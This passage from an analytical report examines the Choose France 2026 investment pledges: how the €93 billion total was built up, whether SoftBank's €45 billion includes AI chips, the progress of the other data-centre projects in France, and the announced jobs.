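The four projects at the bottom cost €7 to 10 billion per gigawatt, a plausible price for land, buildings, electrical equipment and cooling without the computers. Companies such as Data4 rent out space and power, and their tenants usually bring their own computers.

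Nebius, by contrast, sells computing as a cloud service, so it has to own the chips. Its pledge covers cloud infrastructure and services as well as the site. In October, the expected total was still €8 billion. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reported that month that Nebius had raised more money for Béthune and planned to open the site in late 2026.

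The Ohio project is a useful comparison because SoftBank announced it only about two months before the French one. Berthelot put its cost at potentially $500 billion for 10 GW, with roughly $33 billion of gas-fired power. If the $500 billion includes the power plants, removing them lowers the price to about €40 billion per gigawatt, still nearly three times what SoftBank expects to pay in France. Higher American building costs couldn't explain so large a gap, so the Ohio figure almost certainly includes the chips.

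### Whether €45 billion can include the chips

Subtracting the cost of a site without computers from the Nebius and Ohio prices gives a rough cost for the chips and other computing equipment. If land, buildings, power equipment and cooling cost €7 to 10 billion per gigawatt, as in the cheaper French projects, the computing equipment costs about €23 to 26 billion per gigawatt at Béthune and €30 to 36 billion in Ohio. Even the lowest estimate for computing equipment, €23 billion, is well above SoftBank's total of €14.5 billion per gigawatt.

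Nebius's price also covers cloud services, and the sites at Béthune and in Ohio may cost more to build than Data4's. SoftBank would buy far more chips than Nebius and could expect a discount. But these differences would have to be very large for a fully equipped site to cost as little as SoftBank's French price, which is less than half of Nebius's.

The €45 billion could still pay for some of the chips. At €7 to 10 billion per gigawatt, the sites would cost €22 to 31 billion. The remaining €14 to 23 billion would buy enough chips for 0.4 to 0.9 GW. Alternatively, the budget may include no chips, and SoftBank may expect to pay more for its sites than Data4 or Orange. Halls for the densest AI equipment need heavier power supplies and liquid cooling, and a budget that runs to 2031 has to allow for rising prices.

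The budget would cover chips at all three sites only if the cost of chips per gigawatt fell by more than two thirds. It would be unwise to count on such a fall, because although chips get cheaper relative to the computing they do, buyers have tended to switch to newer, more expensive models.

The cost per gigawatt is also uncertain because SoftBank did not specify whether the 3.1 GW of capacity is the power available to the computers or the supply to the whole site. If it is the supply to the site, and cooling and electrical losses take a sixth of it, the computers would get about 2.6 GW. The cost would then be around €17 billion per gigawatt of computing, still only about half of Nebius's price.

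SoftBank's €45 billion is most likely for data centres without most of their chips, which tenants or SoftBank itself would have to buy separately. At the Nebius or Ohio prices, fully equipping the first phase would add €58 billion to €89 billion, bringing its cost to between €103 billion and €134 billion. If SoftBank bought the chips, it would have to raise that extra money on top of the €45 billion. It would have to raise much less if tenants bought them, but the project would then depend on customers willing to spend more on chips than SoftBank spends on the sites.

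SoftBank did not publish a breakdown in either release, though one would settle most of this. It also did not say whether the €45 billion is the full cost of the projects or only its own contribution. The distinction matters at Bosquel, where Sesterce owns part of the joint venture, and for any partners who join later.

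## What the €93 billion announced on 1 June 2026 consisted of

About €79.5 billion of the €93 billion was for data centres, including €45 billion for the first phase of SoftBank's plan. Data-centre equipment and AI offices, research and training added about €3.1 billion. The remaining 57 announcements, which included a steelworks and a production line for Nutella biscuits, came to about €10.3 billion.

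These figures are reconstructed from the summit's press kit, in which Business France (2026) gave a headline total and a paragraph on each of the 71 announcements, but no subtotals by sector. The amounts in those paragraphs add up to €92.9 billion, counting only the new money where a company enlarged an earlier plan.

| Entry | Amount | Wording in the press kit |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | €45 billion | "initial" investment, within a plan of up to €75 billion |
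| Brookfield | €10 billion | increase from €20 billion to "up to" €30 billion |
| Nebius | €8 billion | "over" €8 billion |
| MGX and Bpifrance | €7.5 billion | "approximately", for a site still to be selected |
| Verne and Ardian | €5 billion | "up to" |
| Phoenix | €4 billion | "up to", and "potential" |
| **AI infrastructure (6 entries)** | **€79.5 billion** | |
| Data-centre equipment (2 entries) | €0.2 billion | |
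| AI offices, research and training (6 entries) | €2.9 billion | |
| All other announcements (57 entries) | €10.3 billion | |
| **Sum** | **€92.9 billion** | |

The six data-centre plans make up about 85.5% of the €93 billion, and everything under the kit's AI heading makes up about 89%. SoftBank's €45 billion is about 48% of the total and 57% of the data-centre amount. The other five data-centre plans come to €34.5 billion, more than the roughly €26 billion announced for data centres at the 2025 summit.

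Most of the money was also for one region, Hauts-de-France. SoftBank's three sites, Brookfield's two and Nebius's one are all there, and together they account for about €63 billion, or 68% of the total.

The two equipment entries are small. DSBJ, a Chinese maker of circuit boards, plans to spend €50 million converting French factories it has acquired, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and the French computer maker Bull plan to invest over €120 million in a server partnership. In the group covering AI offices, research and training, the software company Salesforce pledged €2 billion. The other sums are €350 million from the computer maker HPE for a laboratory in Grenoble, €258 million from Databricks, €200 million from Workday and €100 million from SAP. Oracle announced a Paris office without giving a sum. Much of the money in this group will pay for staff and training, though SAP's is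 for a cloud service run from three data-centre sites near Paris.

### How exact the sum is

The kit's cover lists 72 names for 71 announcements because the drug company GSK appears twice. GSK has only one paragraph inside, so the official count of 71 is right. The sum above leaves out a chip-packaging venture between Foxconn, Thales and Radiall that could cost more than €250 million by 2033. The kit presents it as progress on a project from the 2025 summit, and including it would bring the count to 72.

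Seven companies published no amount: Oracle, Chiesi, Luma, Baker Hughes, El Sewedy, GXO and Checkout.com. They may have given the government figures in private, but the published amounts already total close to €93 billion, so a large undisclosed one is unlikely.

Three entries could be counted at either of two amounts, and the table uses the higher one. The drug manufacturer Adragos gave a range of €40 million to €60 million. The Mexican energy company BioEsol plans to finance up to €200 million of projects but to invest only €40 million directly. The property group VGP announced over €1.5 billion, of which it plans to invest €1 billion by 2029.

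The €2 billion figure for Salesforce looks like a currency error. According to its entry, the company is extending a $3.5 billion programme to $5.5 billion, an increase of $2 billion, or about €1.7 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The kit does seem to convert Databricks' pledge, from just over $300 million to €258 million.

Taking the lower figure in all four cases would bring the sum to just under €92 billion. The shares would hardly move.

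### SoftBank at €45 billion

If the government had counted SoftBank's full €75 billion, the same addition would give about €123 billion, €30 billion more than the announced total. Bringing the sum back down to €93 billion would then require leaving out nearly all of the other five data-centre plans, which is implausible.

Macron (2026) also confirmed SoftBank's share directly in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*. Speaking beside Son at the Élysée on the morning of the summit, he put it at nearly half of the €93 billion, "avec les 45 milliards confirmés" (with the 45 billion confirmed). He added that the government had not included the rest, which could bring SoftBank's plan to €75 billion in later years. Euronews (2026) reported the same split that day. The reconstruction therefore only repeats his figure for SoftBank, the largest entry, and is more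 useful for the others, for which he gave no figures.

The government must also have counted only the €10 billion increase in Brookfield's entry, because counting the whole €30 billion would bring the total to about €113 billion.

### Phoenix at €4 billion

The Phoenix entry is less certain. The "up to €4 billion of potential investment" covers the company's whole French programme, and the first campus accounts for only about €100 million of it. Counting only the first campus would lower the sum to €89 billion, so the government appears to have used the larger figure.

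Another calculation gives €93 billion. Seven companies from outside the AI chapter (Marcegaglia, InPost, Revolut, GSK, Sandoz, Tekever and Venturi Space) gave both a new amount and a cumulative total that includes older pledges or spending. Using their cumulative totals adds about €3.5 billion. With Phoenix at €100 million, the sum would then be €92.5 billion, which rounds up to €93 billion. But the government would have had to count old money for these seven companies and exclude it for Brookfield. The simpler explanation is that it counted new money throughout and took Phoenix at its maximum.

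The Paris region's tally suggests that the government counted Verne and Ardian's campus at its maximum value too. Choose Paris Region's *20 investissements directs étrangers pour plus de 7 milliards d'euros* (2026) put the region's share of the summit at more than €7 billion, from 20 investments. The full €5 billion for the campus and Salesforce's €2 billion already add up to €7 billion. If only half of the campus were counted, the region's other pledges would probably be too small to make up the difference.

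### What "confirmed" covers

Much of the list was not yet certain, although Macron called the whole €93 billion "confirmed" and said of the work with SoftBank that "on annonce quand c'est sûr" (we announce when it is certain). Brookfield, Verne and Phoenix each pledged "up to" a stated amount, and MGX had yet to select the site for its €7.5 billion. These four entries total €26.5 billion, a third of the data-centre money.

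Some of the smaller pledges are also openly conditional. The British energy supplier Octopus will spend up to €150 million on a heat-pump factory, but only once French households install enough heat pumps. USA Rare Earth's €175 million pledge is in line with agreements it was still considering with the US Department of Commerce.

Macron used the word just as loosely in the same speech when he described the €87 billion from earlier summits as "confirmed, delivered". That sum includes Brookfield's campus at Cambrai, but ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* (2026) noted that, as of 1 June, nobody had publicly documented a construction phase for Brookfield's projects.

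In the same trade publication, *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) described the €93 billion as a ceiling built from maximum scenarios, except for SoftBank's €45 billion, which it called a firm contractual commitment. The ceiling description fits Phoenix, Verne and Brookfield well, but calling SoftBank's pledge firm is too generous, since the company had yet to sign a lease at Bouchain.

The government therefore seems to have counted only the first phase of SoftBank's investment but the maximum for Phoenix's. It may simply have followed the companies, since SoftBank Group presented only its first phase as part of the summit, while Phoenix gave one figure for its whole French programme. Even so, counting Phoenix's maximum differs from the approach in 2023, when the government apparently left out the extra billion that Pfizer might invest.

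Counting every pledge on the same basis would have given a different total. The total is €123 billion if every pledge is counted at its maximum, and about €86.5 billion if only the first phase is counted wherever a company described one. The lower total counts Phoenix at €0.1 billion and Verne and Ardian at €2.5 billion, since their first phase is half of the planned capacity. It is slightly less than the €87.7 billion from the eight earlier summits, so Macron's claim to have beaten them all combined depends on a few "up to" figures as well as on SoftBank. The earlier totals may also include maximums, in which case a strict recount would lower them too.

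### How much of it was new

Companies had already pledged about half of the 2025 summit's official total at the AI summit three months earlier. The 2026 total includes much less repeated money, because when companies returned with larger plans, the government counted only the increase. Amazon, for example, used the summit to confirm a €15 billion plan for France that it had unveiled in early May, according to Nachez. Its entry in the kit covers only four logistics sites, at just over €400 million.

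Business France's description of the project doesn't make clear whether the €7.5 billion for a second MGX site is part of the Emirati pledge of February 2025 or additional to it. It could be additional, since the partners raised their target to 3 GW from the 1.4 GW planned for the first campus, at Fouju, south-east of Paris.

New pledges in 2026 come to about €85 billion on a cautious count that excludes both MGX and Amazon's logistics sites. This is more than four times the roughly €20 billion that was new in 2025. Without SoftBank, the 2026 total would be about €40 billion, about twice the 2025 figure.

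### The figure of "more than €110 billion" for AI

The Financial Times' *France's €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron's tech ambitions* reported the same week that France had secured more than €110 billion of proposed investments in AI and data centres alone. This is not an error, although it exceeds the official total for all sectors by more than €17 billion.

The Financial Times counted SoftBank at €75 billion. Using that figure in the table instead of €45 billion raises the total for the six data-centre plans from €79.5 billion to €109.5 billion. The article also names Salesforce among the investors, and adding its €2 billion brings the total to €111.5 billion. The newspaper did not publish its working. The obvious alternative is that it also counted Brookfield at €30 billion, but that would give around €130 billion, which fits its figure badly.

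The official total of €93 billion covers every sector but only SoftBank's first phase, whereas the newspaper's €110 billion covers only AI but includes everything SoftBank might spend. Neither figure is wrong, but the €110 billion is not part of the €93 billion, and dividing one by the other does not give AI's share. AI accounts for about €82.6 billion of the summit total.

The Financial Times put the new capacity at roughly 10 GW, compared with about 1.5 GW installed in France at the end of 2025. The 10 GW figure also seems to include older plans. SoftBank's 5 GW, MGX's 3 GW, Data4's 0.7 GW at Escaudain, 0.5 GW each for Verne and Phoenix, and Nebius's 0.24 GW add up to 9.9 GW. But MGX's 3 GW includes the 1.4 GW at Fouju, which the partners had announced a year earlier. Without Fouju, the total is about 8.5 GW, and 1.9 GW of that belongs to the later part of SoftBank's plan, which the government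 did not count.

The six plans come to €109.5 billion at their maximum, close to the €109 billion pledged at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, which Fortune (2025) cited as the backing for Macron's pitch to make France an AI hub. The two totals come from different lists, 16 months apart, and only Brookfield and the Emirati campus appear on both.

### Reports that put €75 billion inside the €93 billion

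The €75 billion is probably not all part of the €93 billion, although several accounts of the summit gave the two sums side by side, which makes it look that way. If it were, the other 70 announcements would total €18 billion, and Brookfield and Nebius alone pledged that much.

Business France's summary of 5 June, *Choose France 2026* (2026), probably encouraged the misreading. It opens with the €93 billion total, then lists highlights, beginning with SoftBank at up to €75 billion, and omits the €45 billion. A reader who saw only this page would naturally conclude that SoftBank accounted for four fifths of the total.

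The Star's *France gets US$108bil in investment pledges* (2026) gave that impression too, by attributing the "bulk" of the €93 billion to SoftBank and mentioning the €75 billion plan immediately afterwards. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, made a different error by assigning the whole €75 billion to three data centres in the north, which account for only the €45 billion first phase.

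Other reports gave the right amount for SoftBank's pledge but slightly misstated its share of the total. Capacity's *SoftBank AI campus drives record €93bn investment haul at Choose France summit* (2026) gave €45 billion for the first phase but linked "more than half" of the total to SoftBank. The share is 48%, although SoftBank accounts for more than half of the data-centre money. ActuIA put SoftBank's commitment at nearly twice all the other announcements combined. The others total about €48 billion, which is slightly more than €45 billion, and even €75 billion would be only about 1.6 times that total.

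About half of the €93 billion, €45 billion, was for SoftBank's data centres, as Reuters' *France attracts $108b foreign investment* (2026) reported. The Paypers (2026) also described €45 billion as the commitment and said it could grow to €75 billion.

### The other 57 announcements

Outside AI, the summit looked much like an ordinary Choose France. The table groups the 57 entries roughly as the press kit does.

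| Sector | Entries | Amount | Largest pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, transport, consumer goods and events | 13 | €3.4 billion | VGP €1.5 billion, InPost €0.5 billion |
| Energy | 8 | €2.8 billion | EDP €1.3 billion, Enertrag €1.1 billion |
| Steel, paper, gases and other heavy industry | 6 | €1.4 billion | Marcegaglia and Smurfit Westrock, €0.6 billion each |
| Health | 11 | €1.1 billion | Boehringer Ingelheim €0.5 billion |
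| Space, defence, metals, vehicles and equipment | 9 | €0.7 billion | USA Rare Earth €0.2 billion |
| Finance | 4 | €0.6 billion | Freedom Holding €0.5 billion |
| Food and farming | 6 | €0.3 billion | Mars €0.1 billion |

Five pledges account for half of the €10.3 billion. The largest is from VGP, a Belgian developer of business parks and warehouses, which plans to build on 250 hectares of former industrial land. EDP of Portugal and Enertrag of Germany will put their combined €2.4 billion mainly into wind farms, solar plants and batteries. Marcegaglia's pledge is for its steelworks at Fos-sur-Mer, and the packaging group Smurfit Westrock will modernise its French sites over three to five years. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* lists the same amounts for all five, but it presumably drew on the same government document, so it is not an independent check.

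Most of the other pledges are far smaller. The median of the 51 entries with an amount is €68 million, which the truck maker Scania pledged for its factory in Angers. SoftBank's first phase is more than 600 times as large. The Angers site already employs 1,500 people and will start assembling electric trucks alongside diesel ones.

Some of the €10.3 billion would not normally count as investment in building something. A Saudi foundation will spend about €250 million to run the Esports World Cup in Paris over the summer, including hotels, ceremonies and broadcasting. The drinks company Diageo has pledged €150 million for "people and brands". Ecolab, an American water-treatment company, is investing €100 million in two French industrial projects, GravitHy and HoloSolis, that other companies are developing. HoloSolis, a solar-panel factory, already appears on the kit's map of projects from earlier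 summits, so anyone adding up factories across the years could easily count it twice.

A few of these pledges also depend on the data-centre boom. Liebherr, a Swiss industrial group, is spending about €90 million to nearly double production of large engines in Colmar, because data centres need them. Prysmian's €28 million for cable factories is partly for digital infrastructure. Counting both as AI investment would raise AI's share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

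### Compared with earlier summits

Pledges outside AI came to €10.3 billion in 2026, nearly 30% more than in 2024, when they were about €8 billion excluding roughly €7 billion for AI and data centres. The 2026 figure was slightly below the overall total for 2022 (€10.8 billion) and well below those for 2023 (€13 billion) and 2024 (€15 billion), all of which include digital projects.

The comparison with 2023 is less favourable to 2026, because almost none of the €13 billion pledged in 2023 was for AI. The available figure for 2025, just under €15 billion, excludes only data centres, so the comparable 2026 figure of €13.4 billion includes AI offices and equipment. But the 2025 figure probably includes nearly €4 billion for two cruise ships, and without them the 2026 figure is higher.

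Foreign companies' interest in the French economy outside AI therefore seems to have held roughly steady since 2022. The number of projects has grown more clearly, from 28 of all kinds in 2023 to 57 outside AI in 2026, but the average amount fell from more than €460 million to about €180 million.

The main difference from 2023 is the lack of a very large factory. In 2023, ProLogium's battery factory alone was worth €5.2 billion. Pledges for factories in 2026, including the two for data-centre equipment, come to about €4 billion, or just over 4% of the €93 billion. The €4 billion also includes some research laboratories and a rocket launch site in French Guiana, but not the factories that SoftBank and Schneider plan in Dunkirk, because neither company has published a cost.

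## The other AI and data-centre pledges and their progress

Five groups of investors besides SoftBank pledged a total of €34.5 billion for data centres at the summit. By early December 2026, only Nebius was close to opening one. Brookfield had land and a developer for its new campus, but MGX, Verne and Phoenix do not appear to have named a site for most of what they promised. Another eight companies or partnerships made smaller AI pledges, mostly for staff, offices and training.

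### Nebius at Béthune

Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out AI computing as a cloud service, pledged over €8 billion "over several years" for a 240 MW site in a former Bridgestone tyre factory at Béthune, near Lille. The company took its present form in 2024, when the Dutch parent of the Russian internet group Yandex sold its Russian business and renamed itself Nebius.

Nebius will be a tenant there. The developer Azur Datacenters bought the factory in September 2025, according to Data Center Map, an industry directory. Azur then agreed to lease the whole 240 MW to Nebius, according to *France AI Data Center Investment* by Inflect, the broker that arranged the deal in late 2025. The lease is a wholesale colocation agreement, which covers space, power and cooling, but not the computers.

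Azur therefore presumably pays for most of the building work, and much of Nebius's €8 billion should go on chips. The two companies have not published how they divide the costs. If the €8 billion excludes construction, the chips at Béthune cost even more per megawatt than a comparison with cheaper sites suggests, and SoftBank's €45 billion is even less likely to include chips.

The opening has been delayed by at least three months. In February 2026, Sterling reported for Reuters that Nebius expected the first capacity by late summer and roughly half the site, which would be 120 MW, by the end of the year. By late October, Mestayer reported, the company planned to open a first 60 MW in December, half the capacity originally due by the end of 2026. In June, Business France still gave 2027 for the full ramp-up, so Nebius would have to add the other 180 MW within a year of opening.

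Béthune may not be the only Nebius site running late. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported in November that delays had affected the company, even though its quarterly revenue was up 571%. Strong demand makes Nebius unlikely to abandon a site it is about to open, but does not speed up construction.

Nebius raised a further €250 million for Béthune in October. That is about 3% of the project's €8 billion, and an eighth of the roughly €2 billion that 60 MW would cost at the project's average price. The rest has to come from other fundraising for the site, the group's own resources or customers. Nebius reported a wider loss for the last quarter of 2025 because of heavy spending on new capacity, so the pace of work at Béthune probably depends on investors continuing to finance the whole group.

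### Brookfield at Cambrai and Escaudain

Brookfield raised its pledge by €10 billion, to as much as €30 billion, for two campuses in Hauts-de-France: the one at Cambrai from 2025 and a new one at Escaudain. Its subsidiary Data4 is in charge of both.

The published costs of the two sites add up to about half of Brookfield's €30 billion pledge. In 2025, Brookfield expected to spend over €10 billion at Cambrai. In a release eleven days after the summit, Data4 (2026) put the cost of the 700 MW campus at Escaudain at €5 billion. Escaudain is the only new campus in Brookfield's pledge, which rose by €10 billion, twice the cost of that campus.

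A change in the Escaudain budget can't be the reason. The project already had a price of €5 billion in January, according to *Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France* (Oladimeji, 2026), and Data4 repeated that price after Brookfield raised its pledge. Neither company seems to have explained the difference, but a few explanations are plausible.

One explanation for the gap is that Brookfield's total includes more than data centres. A quarter of its first €20 billion was for other infrastructure, which TelecomTV's *Brookfield to invest €20bn in France's AI infrastructure* lists as data transfer, chip storage and energy generation. The same share of the new €10 billion would be €2.5 billion, or half of the gap.

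Another is the computers, since Data4's €5 billion is a typical price for a campus without them. If Brookfield or a partner also plans to buy chips for some of the halls, a further €5 billion would equip about 200 MW at the prices implied by the Béthune project.

The €30 billion may instead be a generous upper limit. Data4 plans to invest more than €20 billion by 2030 across six European countries, including the €5 billion for Escaudain. Brookfield's first French pledge already assigned up to €15 billion to Data4 over the same period. Added to the €5 billion for Escaudain, that would use up roughly all of Data4's €20 billion and leave very little for Italy, Spain, Germany, Poland and Greece. Some of Brookfield's money must therefore go through other companies or arrive after 2030, or else the pledge is a maximum that Data4 does not expect to reach.

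The most likely answer is a mixture of the three, with €5 billion for the campus and a less clearly defined €5 billion for equipment, energy and anything else Brookfield may build around it.

More spending at Cambrai could also fill the gap, since Business France named only the two sites. But Data4's own description does not suggest that Cambrai has recently grown. The company called Escaudain, at 700 MW, its largest project in France, although Brookfield had been aiming for 1 GW at Cambrai. Data4 is apparently counting only an early part of the Cambrai campus, which was to start with at least 300 MW.

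Escaudain is the better documented of the two. The site is a former steelworks, unused for 45 years according to Baxtel's directory entry *Data4*. Around the turn of the year, the local federation of municipalities selected Data4 and the construction firm BT Immo to redevelop it. The two companies then had to study whether a data centre was feasible, which Oladimeji expected to take about two months. In June, Data4 announced that the studies had confirmed the conditions for the project. The site also has one of RTE's fast-track connections.

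Data4 allowed another twelve months for more studies and preliminary construction work, so the main construction may not start before mid-2027. BeBeez noted in June that the company had not given a construction timetable or capacity for the first phase. According to Baxtel, the campus will be operating by 2030 if it is approved.

Data4 promised 2,400 permanent jobs in the region, but Business France called the same jobs "indirect". Business France's description is more believable, because SoftBank expects only 900 people to operate more than four times as much capacity. Most of the Escaudain jobs would therefore have to be with suppliers and other local businesses.

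Brookfield had hoped to begin work at Cambrai in 2026, but there was still no public record of construction when the summit opened. Data4 did not report any in its release about Escaudain.

### MGX and Bpifrance: a second campus

MGX and Bpifrance are building Campus IA with Mistral and Nvidia. At the 2026 summit, they pledged about €7.5 billion for a second site, as part of an expansion to as much as 3 GW in France. Business France expected 500 direct jobs during construction and 700 afterwards.

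On 1 June, Business France called the choice of this site "imminent". Six months later, the partners do not appear to have announced one. The 23 November edition of Choose France was a natural occasion to do so, since it was for French companies and Bpifrance and Mistral are both French. But Le Monde Informatique, a French technology publication, highlighted two other data-centre projects from that event, the Orange and Morrison venture and a €110 million site in Normandy by a company called Calcore. The partners may have chosen a location privately, as developers often keep quiet until they control the land.

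The €7.5 billion also looks too small for the whole expansion. The first campus, at Fouju, should eventually have 1.4 GW, which leaves 1.6 GW to reach the 3 GW target. Spread over that remaining capacity, the pledge comes to about €4.7 billion per gigawatt, less than the cheapest comparable French projects cost even excluding computers. It probably pays for a first stage, like the €8.5 billion that the partners committed to Fouju in 2025. Reaching 3 GW would then require a lot of money that nobody has pledged yet.

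Fouju is further along. The partners signed a connection agreement with RTE on 26 January 2026, and in June Business France described the campus as under construction, although the project faces a local dispute. This progress doesn't count towards the new €7.5 billion, but it shows that the same partners can get from a pledge to building work, which took them about sixteen months at Fouju. Fast-track grid connections take three or four years, so a second site chosen in early 2027 would probably not have full power before 2030.

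Mistral is a likely user of the venture's computing capacity. It used to train its models on infrastructure from Microsoft and Google, but is now building its own. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Two months earlier, Microsoft had agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars. It isn't clear whether any of the infrastructure Microsoft uses would be at Campus IA, but the deal shows that a large customer is willing to commit money to AI computing in Europe, which would matter to lenders to a second campus.

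### Verne and Ardian near Paris

Verne and its owner, Ardian, pledged up to €5 billion for a data-centre campus of up to 500 MW in the Paris region. They plan about 250 MW by 2030 and around 330 jobs once the campus is operating. Verne already runs data centres in the Nordic countries and Britain, and Ardian bought it in 2024.

Outsiders can check little about the plan beyond its region, its maximum capacity and the date for half of that capacity. Business France did not name a municipality or mention a permit, a power connection or a customer. The partners are working with national and local authorities, which suggests that they have a location in mind.

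The campus is described as "designed as an AI Gigafactory", a term from an EU programme. The European Commission uses it for very large public-private computing centres that would train advanced AI models, each with about 100,000 of the latest chips. At one to three kilowatts per chip, such a centre needs 100 to 300 MW, and Verne's first phase would be about that size.

The campus is the right size for a gigafactory, but Business France did not claim that the EU had selected it or promised it any money. Other countries want gigafactories too. In October 2026 the French computer maker Bull signed a memorandum of understanding with the Czech operator ČRA to back a candidate in the Czech Republic (Boero, 2026, *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*). The gigafactory label is mostly marketing unless Verne and Ardian are relying on European support for part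 of the €5 billion, in which case they will have to compete for it with projects like that one.

### Phoenix near Lyon

Phoenix Group, an Abu Dhabi company unrelated to the British insurer of the same name, built its business on Bitcoin mining and listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in December 2023. Bitcoin miners run large numbers of specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's ledger, and earn new coins when they succeed.

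Some of this experience carries over to AI, because a miner also has to find cheap electricity, get a grid connection and remove heat from thousands of machines. But a mining site can switch off for a few hours when power is expensive and lose only the earnings from those hours. Customers who rent AI computing expect continuous service, and the chips they rent need very fast networks to work together. Phoenix's record is therefore decent evidence that it can set up sites with a lot of power, but weak evidence that it can run a 500 MW AI business in France.

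Phoenix's firm plan is also much smaller than that. It intends to build an 18 MW campus in the Lyon region with a partner, DC Max, for more than €100 million. The rest of its French programme belongs to a "pipeline" of about 1 GW across Europe, a term developers use for projects at any stage from first talks to a signed contract. The Lyon campus accounts for under 4% of the 500 MW planned for France and about 2.5% of the potential €4 billion.

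At the Lyon price per megawatt, 500 MW would cost about €2.8 billion, well below the €4 billion total. Phoenix may expect later sites to need more expensive cooling and power equipment, or it may have used a round market price of €8 million per megawatt. It named no other sites and gave no opening date for Lyon. A sensible forecast would count the €100 million and treat the other €3.9 billion as investment that Phoenix may or may not make.

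### The smaller pledges: equipment, salaries and offices

The other AI pledges come to about €3.1 billion.

| Company | Pledge | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | €2 billion by 2030 | Paris AI hub, staff, training and grants |
| HPE | €350 million over five years | Research centre in Grenoble, servers, chips, cooling, about 80 engineers |
| Databricks | over €258 million over three years | 200 recruits, training, business development |
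| Workday | over €200 million over three years | Staff in Paris, Lyon and Marseille, partnerships |
| Foxconn and Bull | over €120 million | Production line in Angers |
| SAP | about €100 million over three years | Cloud service run from three data-centre sites, about 100 jobs |
| DSBJ | €50 million | Converting factories to make data-centre equipment |
| Oracle | no amount | Paris office |

Salesforce, Databricks and Workday account for about €2.5 billion, or four fifths of the total, mainly for people and offices. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, gave a separate amount only for its education and training grants, which come to a little over €2.2 million, or about a thousandth of its pledge. The French start-up publication Maddyness reported Salesforce's pledge as $2 billion rather than €2 billion, which supports the suspicion that Business France forgot to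 convert it from dollars.

Databricks, which sells software for managing data and building AI systems, plans to have more than 400 employees in France, according to Maddyness. Its pledge works out at €86 million a year, or roughly €215,000 for each of those employees. Employing and supporting them might cost close to that anyway, so the pledge could largely be the normal budget of a growing French subsidiary. The same may be true of Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. The jobs are worth having, and highly paid ones bring in tax, but these pledges probably won't produce new data centres.

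HPE's €350 million pledge covers an existing research centre and a new laboratory, run with Nvidia, that will have the latest servers and AI chips. HPE has not published how the money is divided. If each of the 80 new engineers cost €120,000 a year, together they would cost about €50 million over five years, so most of the pledge must be for equipment, buildings and existing staff.

SAP, a German maker of business software, has three sites near Paris due in the first quarter of 2027. It is seeking SecNumCloud qualification for them, a French security standard for cloud services that handle sensitive data. SAP's wider plan is to invest €300 million through 2032, but according to the summit entry, only the first €100 million falls in the first three years.

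Only the Foxconn and DSBJ projects in this group are mainly about manufacturing. Foxconn and Bull plan to make AI motherboards, the circuit boards that hold a server's chips, at Angers. If Bull's gigafactory bid in the Czech Republic succeeds, it could bring orders for that line. DSBJ calls its €50 million a first phase. Even if all of HPE's and SAP's money went on equipment, the equipment pledges in this group would total only about €620 million.

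### Which projects are furthest advanced

The ranking below covers only what was new at the 2026 summit. It lists parts of the Brookfield and Phoenix pledges separately because those parts are at very different stages.

| Rank | Project | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nebius, Béthune | €8 billion | First 60 MW due to open that month |
| 2 | Brookfield, Escaudain | €5 billion | Developer selected, feasibility confirmed, preliminary work due by mid-2027 |
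| 3 | Phoenix, first campus | €0.1 billion | Partner, region and capacity known; no opening date |
| 4 | Verne and Ardian | up to €5 billion | Region known; half of the capacity due by 2030 |
| 5 | MGX and Bpifrance, second campus | €7.5 billion | No site announced |
| 6 | Brookfield, remainder of the increase | €5 billion | No published breakdown |
| 7 | Phoenix, other French sites | up to €3.9 billion | "Potential" investment |

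Nebius, ranked first, is far ahead of Data4, ranked second. Nebius has leased a building and is about to install a quarter of its planned capacity, while Data4 is still at the preparatory stage. The order of the next three is more debatable. Verne and Ardian rank above MGX because they have at least narrowed their plan to a region. But MGX and its partners have already brought one campus to the construction stage, so if only one of the two projects gets built, it seems more likely to be the second Campus IA site.

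By value, the pledges have advanced less than the ranking suggests. The 60 MW at Béthune is worth about €2 billion at the project's average price per megawatt, or 6% of the €34.5 billion. Nearly half of the total, €16.4 billion, is for MGX, Verne and later Phoenix sites whose locations have not been made public.

Six months is a short time for projects of this size, though. Business France reported in June that 11 of the 13 companies that promised data centres at the two 2025 summits had secured at least one site. If the 2026 investors keep the same pace, most of them should have land by the summer of 2027.

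## How the total was received and tested, June to November 2026

Along with the €93 billion, the government announced more than 15,600 jobs. Nearly two thirds of them would be in business parks, warehouses and parcel delivery, which accounted for less than 3% of the money. People questioned the record total on several points, including jobs. Journalists and economists also doubted how much the earlier pledges had achieved and whether new ones could make up for a weak economy. The French AI developer Mistral wanted electricity kept for European firms.

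### The 15,600 jobs

Business France did not publish a breakdown of the 15,600 jobs. The permanent jobs in its descriptions of the 71 announcements add up to about 15,150, taking the lower figure where a company gave a range.

| Group | Permanent jobs | Pledged investment |
|---|---|---|
| VGP, Amazon, GXO and InPost | 9,750 | €2.4 billion |
| Data centres | 2,550 | €79.5 billion |
| Everything else | 2,850 | €11 billion |
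| **Sum** | **15,150** | **€92.9 billion** |

This sum excludes construction work and jobs that companies called indirect, such as Brookfield's 2,400 at Escaudain and the 11,250 that VGP expects on top of its 5,000 direct jobs. It also excludes about 2,500 jobs linked to GravitHy and HoloSolis, because Ecolab is only helping to finance those two companies.

Three companies' hiring plans could explain most of the remaining gap of about 450 jobs. The payments company Checkout.com plans to have 200 people in France by the end of the year, but did not say how many it already had. Stallergenes Greer, which makes allergy treatments, plans to expand its workforce of 610 by 12%. The fashion chain Mango is opening 45 shops but did not say how many people it will hire. Four per shop would cover most of the rest.

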